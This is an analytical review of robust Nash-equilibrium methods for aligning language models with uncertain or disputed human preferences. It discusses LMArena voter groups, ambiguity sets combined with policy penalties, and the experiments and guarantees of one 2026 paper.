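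Both bounds also assume that each group's matrix is exact. This is a strong assumption for the LMArena data, where 23 models make 253 pairs and the 2,565 Chinese-language votes average about ten per pair. The reversal rates of 42% to 47% for the five most disputed pairs are similarly uncertain. The highest rate is for Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4. English-language voters preferred Opus 4 and the other three groups preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash, but those three groups cast only 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese votes on this pair. If 40% of Chinese-language voters really preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash, it would still win a majority of five votes 32% of the time.

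### Robust lotteries on real votes

When Khalaf and colleagues allowed any mix of the four languages, the LMArena lottery spread from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone to a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, a wider radius raised the win rate in the worst-off language group and modestly lowered it in the best-off groups. They found a similar trade-off when they grouped voters by ethnicity in HUMAINE, a collection of preference votes that includes voter demographics.

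The ordinary lottery's win rate differed by about 6 percentage points between the votes used to compute it and held-out votes. At radius 1, the gap fell to about 2 points. A smaller gap lets a developer rely more on the win rate she calculates, but it doesn't imply a high win rate, because a lottery chosen without looking at any votes would have no gap on average.

The experiment supports a better worst case across language groups, but it leaves the stability of the lottery's weights largely untested. When the researchers repeated the calculation on 200 samples of the votes, o3 was among the models that gained weight as the radius grew, although it is not one of the four listed above. This suggests that the exact membership of the robust mixture depends on which votes are in the sample.

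### A shared budget for errors

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to training language models. Its ambiguity set contains every matrix for which the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the possible win probabilities from the learned ones, summed over all pairs of answers, are at most a chosen radius. A large error in one entry therefore leaves less room for errors in the others. The paper also keeps the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

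Their motivating case is what they call a fragile consensus. Option a beats b by a slim lead s, while b beats c and c beats a by a solid lead S. The cycle formula gives weights of

(S, S, s)/(2S + s).

With s = 0.03 and S = 0.3, these are 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048. If the slim lead reverses, b beats both rivals and the equilibrium becomes "always b", which is a total variation distance of 0.52 from the original equilibrium. Turning a lead of s into a tie uses −½ log(1 − 4s²) of the budget, which is only 0.002 here.

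The paper describes the solid leads as too large to reverse, since reversing one would take a radius of 0.5 or more. The same formula gives a radius of 0.51 for a lead of 0.4 but only 0.14 for a lead of 0.25, and the experiments use leads between these two. At the tested radii of 0.2 and 0.4, the set also includes matrices in which some of the solid leads are reversed.

The following table compares three ways of choosing a strategy when the slim lead of 0.03 changes direction. The floors are for a uniform error of up to 0.05 in the learned table:

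| Method | Weights when a leads b | Floor | Weights when b leads a | Floor | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary equilibrium** | (0.476, 0.476, 0.048) | 0.452 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.480 | 0.52 |
| **Robust to errors of 0.05, no penalty** | (0.440, 0.507, 0.053) | 0.473 | (0, 0.968, 0.032) | 0.489 | 0.46 |
| **Penalty with τ = 0.05, no ambiguity set** | (0.330, 0.578, 0.092) | 0.461 | (0.261, 0.704, 0.034) | 0.467 | 0.13 |

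Optimizing against the ambiguity set gives the highest worst-case value in both cases but barely reduces how much the strategy changes. As the learned lead of a over b falls from 0.03 to −0.03, most of the change in the robust strategy happens in one jump, at a lead of about −0.004. The penalty with a uniform reference policy reduces the change by three quarters. Its worst-case value is higher than the ordinary equilibrium's when a leads and lower when b leads.

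Using both, as Ahmed and colleagues do, removes the jumps. Their penalised robust score has a single best policy, and falls by at least τD²/2 when the sum of absolute differences from that policy is D. If every matrix in the set moves by at most δ, no policy's score moves by more than δ. Comparing the best policies before and after the change gives τD² ≤ 2δ, so the total variation distance between them is at most

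√(δ/(2τ)).

For δ = 0.002 and τ = 0.05, this limit is 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the penalty without an ambiguity set. The penalty therefore makes the combined method continuous, and the ambiguity set weakens the proven limit.

### Solving the penalised problem

The shared budget makes the calculation difficult. Without a penalty, the worst opponent always picks a single option, so one can find the worst matrix separately for each option. A penalised opponent mixes options, and its best mixture and the worst matrix depend on each other. Ahmed and colleagues replace this problem with a related four-player game: the policy, its opponent, a player who chooses the matrix, and a multiplier that penalises departures from the learned matrix. All four update together, and the final policy is the average over the updates.

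The paper proves that the average policy approaches the best robust score, up to an error term that more updates do not remove. Under the paper's conditions, this term is at least the radius divided by 4τ. At τ = 0.05 and a radius of 0.1, which are settings from its experiments, this lower bound is 0.5. A worst-case win rate can't fall short of 1/2 by more than 0.5, so the guarantee provides no information at these settings. A further assumption about the range of the multiplier would remove the term. The paper states that none of its experiments verifies the guarantees.

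### Experiments with the shared budget

In their cleanest experiment, Ahmed and colleagues compare robust policies with a baseline trained on the learned matrix alone, using 60 artificial prompts, each with three answers and a fragile-consensus matrix. Both the robust policies and the baseline use τ = 0.05 and a uniform reference policy, so the baseline is already steady, like the penalised strategy in the table above. The comparison tests whether the ambiguity set improves the worst case.

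When the evaluation radius matched the training radius, the robust policy raised the penalised worst-case score by an average of 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 for radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. The score rose on all 60 prompts at each radius, and the gains closed 91% to 97% of the gap to the best possible score.

Hedging too widely made policies worse than the baseline at small radii. The policy trained at a radius of 0.4 did worse on average than the baseline at radii of 0.05 and 0.1. It beat the baseline on none of the 60 prompts at 0.05 and on a quarter of them at 0.1. The policy trained at 0.2 also did worse than the baseline at 0.05.

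These radii allow for very large errors. A radius of 0.1 allows an error of about 0.22 in one nearly even entry, whereas an error of 0.02 in every entry of a matrix whose entries are all nearly even would need a radius of only about 0.003. The gains therefore matter most when the population changes or the preference model is poor. For a table estimated from thousands of comparisons per pair, the same radii would mostly cause the losses.

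Another experiment uses opening sentences from 8,000 IMDb film reviews, each with eight machine-written continuations. Three simulated groups of annotators prefer detailed, concise and balanced text respectively, and the learned matrix averages their preferences. The researchers trained policies at five radii and tested each one against random changes of five sizes to the matrix. At τ = 0.01, the robust policy beat or tied with the baseline under 77% to 99% of the changed matrices.

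Each percentage is the share of matrices under which the robust policy beat or tied the baseline, not a win rate. A policy that won 50.1% of comparisons under every matrix would score 100%, and so would a policy identical to the baseline. Scores were highest for the smallest training radius and the smallest changes to the matrix, which suggests that the robust policy was usually ahead on the unchanged matrix too. It can be ahead there because the penalised baseline is not an equilibrium of the game without a penalty, so its advantage may owe little to hedging.

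The last experiment trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Three larger language models, none of them used in training, compared its summaries with the baseline's on 1,000 posts:

| Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 0.708 | 0.577 | 0.492 |
| **0.05** | 0.625 | 0.615 | 0.732 |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.03 either way, so five results are clear wins and 0.492 is a tie. In further runs with a preference model based on single scores and two different language models, eight of twelve results were clear wins, three were ties and one was a loss, at 0.462. The best radius varied between judges, so it is hard to choose a radius from these results.

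On balance, these judges preferred the robust models' summaries. But each result is a win rate against one rival, and Ahmed and colleagues changed the training opponent as well as the ambiguity set. The robust method trains a separate opponent, while the baseline plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy, so a stronger training opponent could explain some of the improvement.
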